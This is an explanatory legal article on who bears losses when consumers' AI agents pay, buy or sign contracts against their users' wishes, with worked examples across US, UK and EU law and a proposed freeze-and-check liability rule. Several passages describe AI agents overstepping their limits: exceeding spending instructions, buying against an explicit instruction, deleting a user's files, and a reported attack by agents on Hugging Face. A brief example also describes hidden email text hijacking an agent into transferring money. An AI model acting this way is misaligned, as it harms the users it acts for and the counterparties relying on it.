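The UK implemented PSD2 through its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU. The rules on consent, refunds and losses after notification are much the same, but the customer bears at most £35 of a loss that occurs before notification. The UK rules also protect customers more when they shop online. If someone uses a customer's card without authority in a contract made at a distance, she generally bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. To charge her for a disputed online order, a British bank would therefore usually have to show that she authorized it, because proving that she was grossly negligent in sharing her card wouldn't be enough.

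Those rules don't help a customer who authorized a bank transfer because a criminal deceived her. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud, called authorized push payment fraud. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and charities that send money within the UK by bank transfer, but not by card. When it began, the limit was £85,000 per claim, and the sending bank could deduct up to £100. That bank normally had to pay within five business days and could recover half from the bank that received the money. The sending bank could refuse to pay if the customer had been grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable.

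Victims made 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. An independent review of the scheme was due to report by the end of September 2026.

The reimbursement scheme won't cover an agent that buys the wrong thing from an honest shop, because nobody committed fraud. It's less clear what happens when an agent pays £2,000 to a criminal after reading a false invoice that the customer may never have seen. The bank could argue that the 2017 regulations don't apply because she authorized the payment by giving the agent access, and that the scheme doesn't apply because the criminal deceived the software rather than her. She should make both claims and ask the bank to answer each one. If the payment was unauthorized, the 2017 regulations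 are the better route because, unlike the scheme, they don't limit the refund to £85,000.

On March 25, 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British payment firms, committed to considering "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments," as Payment Expert (2026) reported. The law firm Browne Jacobson found nothing on the subject in the regulator's earlier supervisory messages to payment firms. The commitment doesn't change who bears a loss today.

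The Treasury then consulted from July 14 to October 6 on authentication and liability for payments by AI agents, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*. The Treasury also proposed moving detailed technical requirements from the 2017 regulations into the FCA's own rules. Pinsent Masons argue that strong customer authentication doesn't suit agents that make several purchases on their own, and expect new rules on consent and liability. If the FCA takes over the technical requirements, it could decide whether an agent may use its own credential in place of the customer's password or fingerprint.

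## Withdrawing the power to sign contracts and documents

A refund from the bank doesn't cancel the contract that the payment was for. The caterer's agent committed her to twelve months of table linen without making a payment, and it can still sign more contracts after her card and bank login stop working. She has to withdraw its power to sign as a separate step.

### How a program can bind its user

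The main American rules are in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The law firm Proskauer concludes that AI agents arguably fit the act's definition of an electronic agent, which covers any program that someone uses to initiate or respond to transactions without human review.

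Section 9 attributes a signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment treats the acts of a person's software as that person's own. One of its examples is a computer that sends a purchase order in its owner's name when stock runs low. The owner's intention to sign "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The caterer therefore can't escape the linen contract just by showing that no human meant to sign it.

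Proskauer points out that an AI agent's developer and user may be different parties who want different things. For example, a developer could build an agent that favors the developer's retail partners. The act's drafters foresaw programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left room for courts to read the definition accordingly.

The act has no rule on revocation, but its reliance on "use" gives the caterer an argument. Once she has stopped the program and told the provider that its authority is over, she is arguably no longer using it, and if it signs anything afterwards, only the provider is running it. The other side would answer that she started the program and gave it her signing account, which seems a stronger answer if she did nothing to warn them.

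UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a program's act by the procedure the parties agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the program for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the program, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the act. These factors might conflict after a revocation, if the provider controls the program but the user still benefits from the act.

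Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party can't rely on an agent's act if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The article also covers interference by outsiders, so it could help a user whose agent was hijacked. It probably wouldn't cancel the linen contract, because a year's supply of linen is an ordinary order for a caterer. It would be more likely to apply if the agent had ordered 40,000 tablecloths for a firm that serves weddings of 100, because the linen company should have questioned that order.

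### The rule on errors is narrower than it looks

Under section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the result if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Suppose the caterer herself types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering napkins from a shop's website that has no confirmation page. She can cancel if she promptly reports the error, follows reasonable instructions for returning the napkins and hasn't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right by contract.

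The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* and Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* both read section 10(2) as also letting users cancel transactions that their own AI agents entered into by mistake, if the users had no chance to correct it. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which covers only mistakes that a person makes herself while using someone else's program. The official comment adds that an error by the program is a system error, to which section 10(2) doesn't apply.

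The caterer could argue that the agent belongs to its provider, not to her, and that she made an error in instructing it. That might give her a right against the provider. It's less clear why the linen company should lose its contract because another company's app had no confirmation screen. Asking users to confirm purchases is still good practice, but users shouldn't count on a right to cancel when the app doesn't ask.

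Section 10(1) could help the caterer more if she plans ahead. If two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught. She and the linen company might agree to confirm every order over $1,000 by telephone. If the company then skipped the call, she could avoid an order the agent had garbled. But an order from a revoked agent may not count as an "error", so the agreement should also cover revocation.

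Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Stern and Greenwood explain that a party can undo a contract because of her own mistake if it concerned a basic assumption, hurt her materially and wasn't a risk she bore. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or the mistake must make enforcement unconscionable. In their example, an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas, and mentions the Texas conference in its note to the hotel. The customer has a decent argument that the hotel should have noticed the mistake from the note, but a court might still decide that people who let software book unsupervised accept the risk of such mistakes.

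### Disabling each way of signing

The agent signed the linen contract through the caterer's online signing account. A signature of this kind is little more than the platform's record that somebody with her login, or with a link sent to her email address, clicked a button. To disable it, she should:

1. Remove the agent's access to her inbox, because many platforms let a recipient sign from an emailed link without logging in.
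2. Change the signing password, end all open sessions and disconnect the agent from the account's list of apps.
3. Decline any document waiting for her signature, or ask the sender to cancel it.
4. Download the record of everything the account has signed.

Many e-signature platforms seal the finished document with their own certificate. A green tick in a PDF reader then shows that nobody has altered the document since then, but it doesn't show that the caterer wanted to sign it. No general rule sets when closing an account on such a platform takes legal effect against a counterparty. The agent can't sign there once the platform locks it out, but the account's record may still persuade a court that an earlier signature was the caterer's.

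The record of a transaction doesn't always show whether the account holder is bound by it. In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a woman wasn't bound by a sale that her partner had listed through her eBay account without her knowledge. Her failure to keep the password safe wasn't enough to bind her. A user who deliberately gives an agent her password has a weaker case for not being bound by what it does.

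A certificate-based signature uses a private key, which produces a code unique to each document. A certificate from a company called a certification authority links the matching public key to a named person, so anyone can check who signed and whether the text has changed. If the caterer's key is on a USB device, she should unplug it. If a signing service holds the key, she should change the PIN and cut off the agent's access. She should do this before asking the certification authority to revoke the certificate, because that request takes longer to have an effect. She should also ask the authority to confirm in writing exactly when it publishes the revocation. If the key was an ordinary file on her computer, deleting it doesn't delete copies the agent may have made.

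To withdraw a power of attorney, the principal signs a written revocation, notarized if local law requires it, and gives it to whoever holds the power. She should collect the original power of attorney and any copies, and record the revocation at any public registry where the power is recorded. Revoking the power doesn't revoke a certificate that its holder uses to sign, so she has to revoke both.

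| Way of signing | When new signatures stop | When the change takes legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online signing account | When the platform ends the agent's access, including through emailed links | No fixed moment; it depends largely on what each counterparty knew |
| Certificate | When the agent can no longer use the key | In the EU, when the issuer publishes the revocation |
| Power of attorney | When the holder stops using it | Against the holder, on notice; against others, often only when they know |

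### What happens when the check fails

As with access tokens, a counterparty can check whether a certificate has been revoked by consulting a published list or sending a live query. The list, signed by the certification authority, gives each revoked certificate's serial number, when it was revoked and when the next list is due. The answer to a live query is "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

Unlike access tokens, signatures may be checked years later. The person checking needs to know whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, but the date in the document may come from the signer's own computer. If a certificate was revoked on Friday, an agent that still had the key on Saturday could put Thursday's date on a contract. A timestamp from an independent service prevents this by showing that the signature existed by a certain time. Without one, a landlord who holds a lease signed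 with a since-revoked certificate may struggle to prove that it was signed before the revocation.

Software also needs a rule for when it can't reach the certification authority to check a certificate's status. Many web browsers have accepted the certificate anyway, because status servers can fail without any attack and people dislike being locked out of websites. This is called failing open, and it defeats the purpose of revocation. A thief who has a stolen key and can interfere with the landlord's internet connection only has to block the status check, and the landlord's software will accept the revoked certificate.

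Software for signing contracts should fail closed, which means refusing any certificate it can't check and treating "unknown" as a reason to wait. One broken server could then hold up thousands of legitimate signatures, but a landlord can usually wait an hour before accepting a one-year lease.

### The EU's 24 hours

Qualified certificates under the EU's 2014 eIDAS Regulation come from supervised providers and support signatures with the same legal effect as handwritten ones. Article 24 requires a provider that revokes a certificate to publish the revocation "in a timely manner", and in any event within 24 hours of receiving the request. The revocation takes effect immediately on publication and is permanent, but national law may also allow temporary suspension.

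The signer therefore bears the risk until the revocation is published, and anyone relying on the certificate bears it afterwards. Suppose the caterer had such a certificate, asked the provider to revoke it at 9:15 on Friday morning, and the provider published the revocation at 10:45. At 10:30 the certificate is still valid, although she has done everything asked of her. At 3 p.m. it is invalid, even if a supplier's software accepts it because the software is using a list downloaded at 8 a.m.

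A provider that took 30 hours would have broken the rule, and would be liable for resulting losses unless it proved that it had acted neither carelessly nor deliberately. A provider that took 20 hours could say it met the deadline, though the signer might reply that 20 hours isn't "timely" when a computer can publish the entry in minutes.

The regulation largely leaves it to national law to decide who is bound by a contract. It also expects a high level of confidence that only the signer controls the key. If she gives the key to an agent on another company's servers, the signature may be weaker than the other party thought. But a court can't reject a signature merely because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified standard, so the contract may still be valid.

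### Two precedents for a duty to check

None of this clearly obliges a counterparty to check a certificate. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002), which UNCITRAL had adopted the year before, does. It gives each side a job:

- **The signer (Article 8)** must take reasonable care of her key. If she knows that somebody has compromised it, or knows of a substantial risk of this, she must notify the people likely to rely on it without undue delay.
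- **The certificate provider (Article 9)** must give those people a reasonably accessible way to find out whether the key is still valid, and whether it offers a timely revocation service. If it offers one, it must keep it available.
- **The relying party (Article 11)**, meaning whoever acts on the signature, must take reasonable steps to check whether the certificate is valid, suspended or revoked, and must observe any limits on it.

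Each party bears "the legal consequences" of failing to do its job. This rule is close to the proposal that counterparties who ignore a revocation should pay. The duty to observe limits could be just as useful. If the caterer's certificate had been valid only for contracts worth up to $1,000, the linen company would have had to notice that a year's supply cost more.

The model law doesn't define the legal consequences, and UNCITRAL (2001) describes its rules of conduct as possible guidelines for assessing duties and liabilities. The law covers commercial activities and doesn't override consumer protection. It refers to a "compromised" key and doesn't mention a signer who has changed her mind about an agent. But if the agent can still use the key against her wishes, there is at least a substantial risk of misuse, so she should give notice.

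Utah's more ambitious Digital Signature Act, signed on March 9, 1995, had already set up a system of licensed certification authorities and public databases of certificates. The act gave a digital signature full legal force only if it matched a valid certificate, and a recipient who unreasonably relied on a signature took the risk that it was forged. Recipients therefore had a strong reason to check the databases.

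Key holders had a strong reason not to take part. Biddle (1996) argued in *Misplaced Priorities* that the act exposed them to potentially unlimited losses and made it hard for them to prove their side of a dispute, while in practice capping what the certification authorities would pay. American law caps a cardholder's loss from a stolen card number, but someone whose signing key was stolen could lose the value of whatever the thief signed.

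Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* reported that governments from Oregon to Chile and Germany had used the act or were using it as a blueprint. But the Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) made it optional for the state's agency to act as a certification authority. The same year, Utah adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which doesn't require electronic signatures to use any particular technology. By December 2005 nobody was using the older law, according to *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005), and its repeal took effect on May 1, 2006.

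The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons why the Utah act failed. The act committed the state to one technology just as the uniform act and a federal statute made the choice of technology irrelevant, and that technology was never widely used in the state. Neither reason counts against a duty to check, which was hardly tested because so few people signed this way. The act's history is better evidence against tying such a duty to a single technology, and Biddle's criticism suggests that lawmakers also shouldn't leave the signer with unlimited losses.

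### A lease signed 30 minutes too late

Suppose the caterer's agent has also been looking for storage space, and she gave it access to her signing key. At 9:15 on Friday she presses the stop button, sends the provider a written revocation and asks the certification authority to revoke her certificate. The agent's program has already queued a signing job on the provider's servers. At 9:45 the job signs a one-year lease on a storage unit at $600 a month, or $7,200 in total. The landlord checks the certificate at 9:50 and receives the status "good". The authority publishes the revocation at 10:45.

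The table gives the likely result if the landlord did not know the agent had lost its authority, and the likely result if she had phoned him at 9:20 to tell him.

| Rules | Landlord knew nothing | She telephoned at 9:20 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, with US agency law | She is probably bound | She probably isn't | Whether she was still "using" the program |
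| Model Law on Automated Contracting | She is probably bound | She probably isn't, if the country adopted Article 8 | Who "uses" a program after its user has tried to stop it |
| Model Law on Electronic Signatures | No clear answer | The landlord has a weak case | What the "legal consequences" are |
| EU certificate rules, with German contract law | She is probably bound | She probably isn't | Whether the signature is hers if she shared the key |
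| Utah's former act | She was probably bound | The landlord had a weak case | How she could have proved that the signature wasn't hers |

In the United States, the agent's actual authority had probably ended by 9:45, but the landlord had a working signature made with a key she had let the agent use. Unless something should have made him suspicious, he could reasonably believe the agent was still acting for her. She could argue that he never dealt with her and relied only on a machine's answer. That argument is weaker because the certificate named her and she had applied for it.

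The Model Law on Electronic Signatures is hard to apply to this case because everyone did what they were supposed to do. The caterer promptly asked for revocation, and the landlord checked. Even if he hadn't, the result should arguably be the same, since a check at 9:50 would have shown that the certificate was valid. A duty to check protects the signer only once a check would reveal the revocation.

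To be protected under Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a user must show that she couldn't reasonably have expected the agent to sign. A user who has just stopped her agent doesn't expect it to sign a lease, but the landlord could point to the authority's warning that revocation might take up to 24 hours. It would be odd if she lost her protection because she had read the warning. A court could avoid this by asking whether she should have expected this particular lease, rather than whether she knew that a late signature was possible.

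Calling the landlord changes the result under most of these rules because it notifies him directly and doesn't depend on publication. But she can call him only if she knows about him, and the agent may have found him that morning. If the agent's activity log shows a lease under negotiation, she should call that landlord before she calls the certification authority.

If she can't avoid the lease, she is unlikely to recover the $7,200 from the certification authority under the EU rule, because the authority published the revocation in an hour and a half, before its deadline of 9:15 on Saturday.

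## Tracing a loss and claiming it back

An agent that goes wrong can cause several kinds of loss in one week, each covered by different rules and with a different party to claim against. The user should work through four questions for each disputed item.

1. What kind of loss is it? She should note where the order came from and when it started.
2. When did each party learn that the agent's authority had ended? The agent provider, the bank and the merchant may have learned at three different times. She should compare those times with the moment the payment or contract started, not with the date on her statement.
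3. Which rules apply? Payment law depends on the country and the kind of account. Contract law decides separately whether she owes the merchant anything, so one purchase may need two answers.
4. Who is left to claim against? Returning the goods is usually cheapest, followed by a claim against the bank or card issuer, and then one against the agent provider. She can't recover the same dollar twice.

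A consumer shouldn't delay her bank claim while she pursues the others. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give the company and the user 60 days to settle a dispute informally before either can start arbitration. An American consumer usually has only 60 days from her statement to report an error to her bank. If she waits to see what OpenAI offers, she may lose the bank claim, which is the better one.

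### A week of losses worth $3,740

Suppose the caterer's household agent has her personal credit card and the login to her personal checking account. On Monday she asks it to buy a kitchen television for no more than $300, and it buys one for $640 with the card. On Tuesday, hidden text in an email hijacks the agent, which transfers $900 from the checking account to a stranger. On Wednesday the agent uses the card to order $150 worth of lampshades that she asked for.

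At 9:00 on Thursday morning, she revokes the agent's authority with its provider and emails a furniture shop the agent has been dealing with. The shop replies at 9:20 that it has received her message. At 9:40, a job already waiting on the provider's servers transfers $350 from her checking account. She calls the bank at 10:00, and at 10:20 another job transfers $500. The lampshade charge settles on Friday. On Saturday the agent orders a $1,200 sofa from the furniture shop, payable on delivery.

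The table shows who probably bears each loss, before any claim against the agent provider. The EU column covers the Dublin customer, assuming the same losses in euros.

| Loss | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 640 television, beyond instructions | The user | **Unsettled:** the user if the agent's purchase counts as her consent, otherwise mainly her bank |
| 900 transfer by the hijacked agent | **Unsettled:** the bank if the law treats the attacker as having made the transfer, otherwise the user | **Unsettled:** mainly the bank if the transfer was unauthorized and she wasn't grossly negligent, otherwise the user |
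| 150 card order, placed before revocation and settled after | The user | The user |
| 350 transfer, after she told the provider but before she told the bank | The user | **Unsettled:** the bank can say that it received valid credentials and no warning |
| 500 transfer, after she told the bank | The bank | The bank, if she reported that the agent might misuse her login |
| 1,200 sofa, from a shop that had received the revocation | The shop | Probably the shop, though national contract law decides |

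The same program made the $350 and $500 transfers from the same account, 40 minutes apart, but she called the bank between them. The sofa is an easier case because the shop had acknowledged her message two days earlier, so it could hardly have believed on Saturday that the agent still acted for her. The shop's loss should also be well under $1,200, because it can sell the sofa to someone else.

In the United States, the user probably bears $1,140, or $2,040 if she also loses the argument about the hijacked transfer. The bank and the shop bear the other $1,700.

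The Dublin customer can recover two of her losses without relying on payment law. EU consumers who buy goods online can generally return them within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, unless the goods were made to order. She can return the television and the lampshades and recover €790, less the cost of sending them back. That leaves the €900 and €350 transfers. She might bear all €1,250, or almost none of it if a court finds that both transfers were unauthorized and that she wasn't grossly negligent.

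American law gives online shoppers no general right to change their minds, so the caterer depends on the shop's return policy or on extra cover. Muse purchases come with protections from Link, Stripe's wallet, including free returns and a return guarantee on eligible items, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout*. An insurer provides this cover, and under Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections*, Stripe owes the customer nothing if the insurer refuses to pay. For an unwanted television, a free return will probably still be quicker than any legal claim.

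A separate bank account would have reduced the amount transferred. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends giving an agent a dedicated checking account with a limited balance. If that account had held $1,000 with no overdraft, the $900 transfer would have gone through and the other two would have failed.

### What agent providers agree to pay

Except for the lampshades, every loss the American user might bear came from the provider's software doing something she didn't want. Goodwin considers disputes between users and providers unresolved, and expects them to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In November, a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed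 Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

The companies' contracts do the opposite. The table compares OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which have a section on Dots, with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), which cover agents that pay through Link. OpenAI's cap comes from its general terms of use.

| Company | Unwanted purchases | Revocation | Limit on what it pays |
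|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user is responsible for transactions made on her behalf and must promptly raise errors with her bank or payment provider | The section on Dots has no rule on it | 12 months' fees for the service or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | The user is responsible for all "Actions", which may not work as she intended | The user can close her account at any time | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
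| Stripe | The user is responsible, even for bugs and hallucinations, unless Stripe's own technical failure caused the purchase | Disconnecting an agent stops new purchases through Link, but not payments she has already approved | $200 or, for certain digital orders, the price if greater |

A user who has paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. Anthropic's cap would be $120 on the same fees. Both sums are small next to the combined $990 that the television and the $350 transfer cost her.

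Stripe has announced that Muse, Grok Bot and Instinct can all pay through Link, so its terms affect users of all three agents. Link offers American consumers protection for "Unauthorized Transactions", but under the terms a purchase by a connected agent never counts as one. If Regulation E gives Link a bank's duties, this clause may conflict with the same ban on waivers as Citi's. When Link pays with a separate card of its own, the customer also loses the benefits of her underlying card. Those might include American Express's cover for agents' mistakes, which no other card provider offered in November, according to Kiplinger.

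Disconnecting the agent improves her position. Under Stripe's terms, a disconnected agent can't start transactions through Link, so if one gets through anyway, the exception for Stripe's technical failures seems to apply. Once users report their credentials compromised, they also aren't responsible for what anyone does with those credentials. It's safer for her to both disconnect the agent and report the credentials, since Stripe could argue that an agent she connected on purpose didn't compromise anything.

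In March, Meta similarly made users of Moltbook, its social network for AI agents, solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

These caps aren't always enforceable. California law governs both OpenAI's and Stripe's American terms, and it doesn't let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or willful injury. Courts are much more willing to enforce a cap on liability for ordinary carelessness. In the EU, a consumer can challenge a very low cap as an unfair term, and OpenAI has separate terms for users there.

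### Legal claims against the provider

To claim breach of contract, the user has to identify a promise the provider broke. This is hard when the agent followed her instructions but made poor choices about details she hadn't specified. Goodwin's example is a flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves her one hour between planes to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable connection was an implied condition, and the provider could answer that she never mentioned it.

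Her claim for the television is stronger if the provider's app had a setting for a $300 limit and the software ignored it. If she only typed the limit into a chat, the provider will point to its warnings that agents misread instructions. Her best claim is for the $350 transfer, because the provider's own servers sent the money 40 minutes after she told the provider to stop. The law firm Goodwin advises providers to make sure a revocation takes effect before the next transaction. That advice might help her show what a careful provider would do, although it isn't a legal standard.

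A user suing for negligence wouldn't have to prove that the provider broke a promise, but American courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2022 to a homeowner's claim that his bank carelessly handled his requests to modify a loan. A user whose agent sent $350 to the wrong place would face the same objection. She might argue that a company trusted with her money owes her a greater duty than an ordinary seller does, as some professionals do, but providers try to rule out any such relationship in their terms.

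A misrepresentation claim is more promising where a company advertised a safeguard that didn't work. Gear Live (2026) reported that Meta describes Muse as asking permission before it buys anything. A user whose Muse bought a television without asking could argue that she relied on that description when she connected her card. Meta's executives gave Axios a more guarded description, saying that Muse asks about more sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta could argue that the purchase was one of those tasks. To prove fraud, she would also need to show that Meta knew the description was false or didn't care whether it was true, but consumer-protection statutes often require less.

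Courts take AI companies' advertising seriously. In November, a federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action against Anthropic proceed, finding its advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The case is about how much use subscribers got for their money, and the judge hasn't decided whether the advertising misled anyone.

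Product liability probably won't help with any item in the ledger. In the United States it mainly covers injury and damage to other property, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Its preamble states that purely financial loss doesn't by itself trigger liability, so the directive doesn't cover a mistaken transfer or an overpriced television.

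The directive could apply if the agent destroyed something. Axios mentions Summer Yue of Meta, whose AI agent deleted files from her Mac. A European consumer who lost family photos that way could claim the cost of restoring them if a software defect caused the loss. The caterer couldn't claim for her business records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault by AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

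Small claims court is usually the sensible place to recover sums like these. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to individual arbitration and ban class actions, but they exempt individual small claims. A user can also opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating her account. The $100 or 12-month cap applies in small claims court too, so she should be ready to explain why it doesn't cover her claim.

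### Who holds the evidence

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from her account, the agent provider has her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she gave the agent.

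| Record | Who usually has it | What it helps to prove | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and activity log | The agent provider | What she asked for and what the agent did | She may be suing the company that keeps it |
| Signed mandate | The wallet, the shop and the agent provider | The limits she approved | It looks the same after she revokes it |
| Payment record | The bank, card issuer or wallet | When the payment started and settled | It doesn't include her instructions |
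| Revocation receipt | The company that issued it, and the user | When that company knew | It proves nothing about anyone else's knowledge |

A revocation receipt is a recipient's time-stamped confirmation that it has received the revocation. The furniture shop's 9:20 reply is a simple example, and it is stronger evidence than the email in the user's sent folder because the shop can't easily deny having written it. A good receipt identifies the agent, the authority that ended, and the times the company received the revocation and acted on it. For the ledger, the user needs receipts from the provider, the bank and the shop.

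Times matter most for the two transfers on Thursday. If it is winter in New York and the provider keeps its log in Coordinated Universal Time, the $350 transfer made at 9:40 local time appears at 14:40. A reader who took 14:40 for local time would think the transfer came hours after her 10:00 call and wrongly blame the bank. Bank statements often show only the day a payment posted, so she should ask the bank for the exact time each transfer started.

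The user may not have direct access to some of the provider's records. Gear Live reported that, according to Meta, Muse keeps an audit trail and a second program, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel's records might show whether it approved a disputed purchase, but both programs run on a machine in Meta's cloud, so the user would have to ask Meta for those records. She should ask the provider in writing to preserve all records relating to the disputed dates. The Dublin customer can also use European data-protection law to demand a copy of her personal data, which the provider must normally supply within a month.

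Purchases through Link are easier to trace because the wallet logs each one, according to Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control*. Each charge appears on the card statement with the label "LNKAGNT" and the merchant's name, so she can tell the agent's purchases from her own.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would improve some of these records. It would generally require agents with limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and would have a federal standards agency identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Fortune's article points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require the chain of evidence across companies that the shirt buyer lacks. Visa already requires registered agent providers to verify the user's instruction and keep records, Goodwin notes, but a provider that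 complies can still face claims from its customers.

### The courts so far

As of December 2026, there was no known court decision or pending case on who pays when a consumer's AI agent makes an unauthorized purchase. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the broader question of who is responsible for harm to consumers "wide open."

The closest cases concern other harms. California is suing OpenAI after 700 OpenAI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). If the state wins, that could support the argument that companies are responsible for what their agents do. But OpenAI was testing those agents itself, so it couldn't blame a customer's instructions, as it could if Dots bought the wrong television. In August, a federal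 appeals court narrowed the main federal computer-crime statute in a case involving the AI company Perplexity, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* (2026). That ruling affects when an agent can legally access a website, but not who pays for what the agent buys there.

Disputes over a $640 television are unlikely to set a precedent soon. Most users will return the goods, accept a refund or give up, and those who persist will often end up in arbitration or small claims court, which rarely produce published decisions. A regulator's lawsuit or a large loss by a business is more likely to bring the question before an appeals court.

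## Designing a rule that charges losses to those who ignore a revocation

Legislators and card networks could decide, without waiting for an appeals court, who pays when a counterparty deals with an agent whose user has tried to stop it. Today the caterer has to warn her agent provider, her banks and her suppliers separately, and each warning generally protects her only against the party that receives it.

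### The proposal in five parts

A liability shift for AI agents would work like this:

1. A user can freeze her agent in one place.
2. The freeze takes effect at a fixed time that anyone can look up.
3. A counterparty has to check the agent's status before it accepts an order, payment or signature from the agent.
4. A counterparty that skips the check and deals with a frozen agent bears the loss.
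5. A counterparty that checks and gets the answer "active" can keep the payment or enforce the contract.

A permanent revocation would have the same effect. The freeze matters more in practice because a user who isn't yet sure anything is wrong will hesitate to do something she can't undo. The duties to check certificates and the EU's rule on losses after notification already provide parts of this, but neither gives a user one button that works against everyone.

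The freeze button could be in the agent provider's app, which can also halt the program. But a user who distrusts the provider would still have to rely on it, and an open-source agent on her laptop has no provider. A bank or wallet can block only payments. A public freeze service could also cover contracts, but its failure would affect every agent in the country, and it would hold a list of who uses which agent. A compromise would be to license several services and require each to pass every freeze to the others.

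The shop also has to recognize the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that each agent register its own credential with the shop, linked to the user's account but separately revocable. A shop can't look up an agent that logs in with its user's password, so the duty to check would mostly apply to agents that identify themselves. That gives users a reason to stop sharing passwords, but it also gives shops a reason to close their separate access for agents and let them use the ordinary website, where the shops would have no duty to check. The duty should therefore extend to a shop that has good reason to think it is dealing with an agent.

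The choice of a fixed time is harder than it looks. If the freeze takes effect when the user taps the button, a shop that checked one second earlier could lose its money. If it takes effect when each shop hears of it, there are as many effective times as there are shops. A short grace period after the service receives the freeze gives everyone the same time, provided that:

**Grace period ≥ time between published updates + time a shop may keep a saved copy**

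If the list of frozen agents is updated every five minutes and shops can rely on a copy for ten, a freeze received at 9:15 can take effect at 9:30. Letting shops use each copy for longer saves them work but gives a frozen agent more time to spend money.

The rule also has to define what counts as checking for a revocation. A live answer or a recent enough signed status record would do. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol, makes the record's permitted age depend partly on the risk of the transaction. A florist might use a ten-minute-old record for a $30 bouquet, while a bank should check again before it sends $2,400 to a new payee. In *Agent Authenticator*, the first of nine checks confirms that the credential exists and hasn't been revoked, before the shop looks at what the agent wants to buy.

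The rule could require shops to check again before shipping expensive orders. That might have caught the caterer's second batch of dishes, which shipped days after the order. The check should only pause the shipment while the shop asks the customer. Otherwise, customers could use a freeze to cancel a binding contract.

The table applies the rule to a freeze that the service receives at 9:15 and that takes effect at 9:30.

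| Shop accepts the order | What the shop did | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | Checked or not | Whoever bears it under existing law |
| 9:20 | Hadn't heard of the freeze | The user up to a small cap, then the freeze service |
| 9:20 | Had taken a call from the user about it | The shop |
| 9:40 | Didn't check | The shop |
| 9:40 | Checked, and the service wrongly answered "active" | The freeze service |

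Charging the service for most of the loss in the grace period gives it a reason to publish updates faster. The service would need insurance or a fee on each check to cover that charge. The shop's share should be the actual loss, not the price. If the shop gets a $120 lamp back and resells it for $100, the loss is $20 plus postage.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that it makes sense to charge the cost of an accident to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the least expense. That party will take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, and otherwise skip it.

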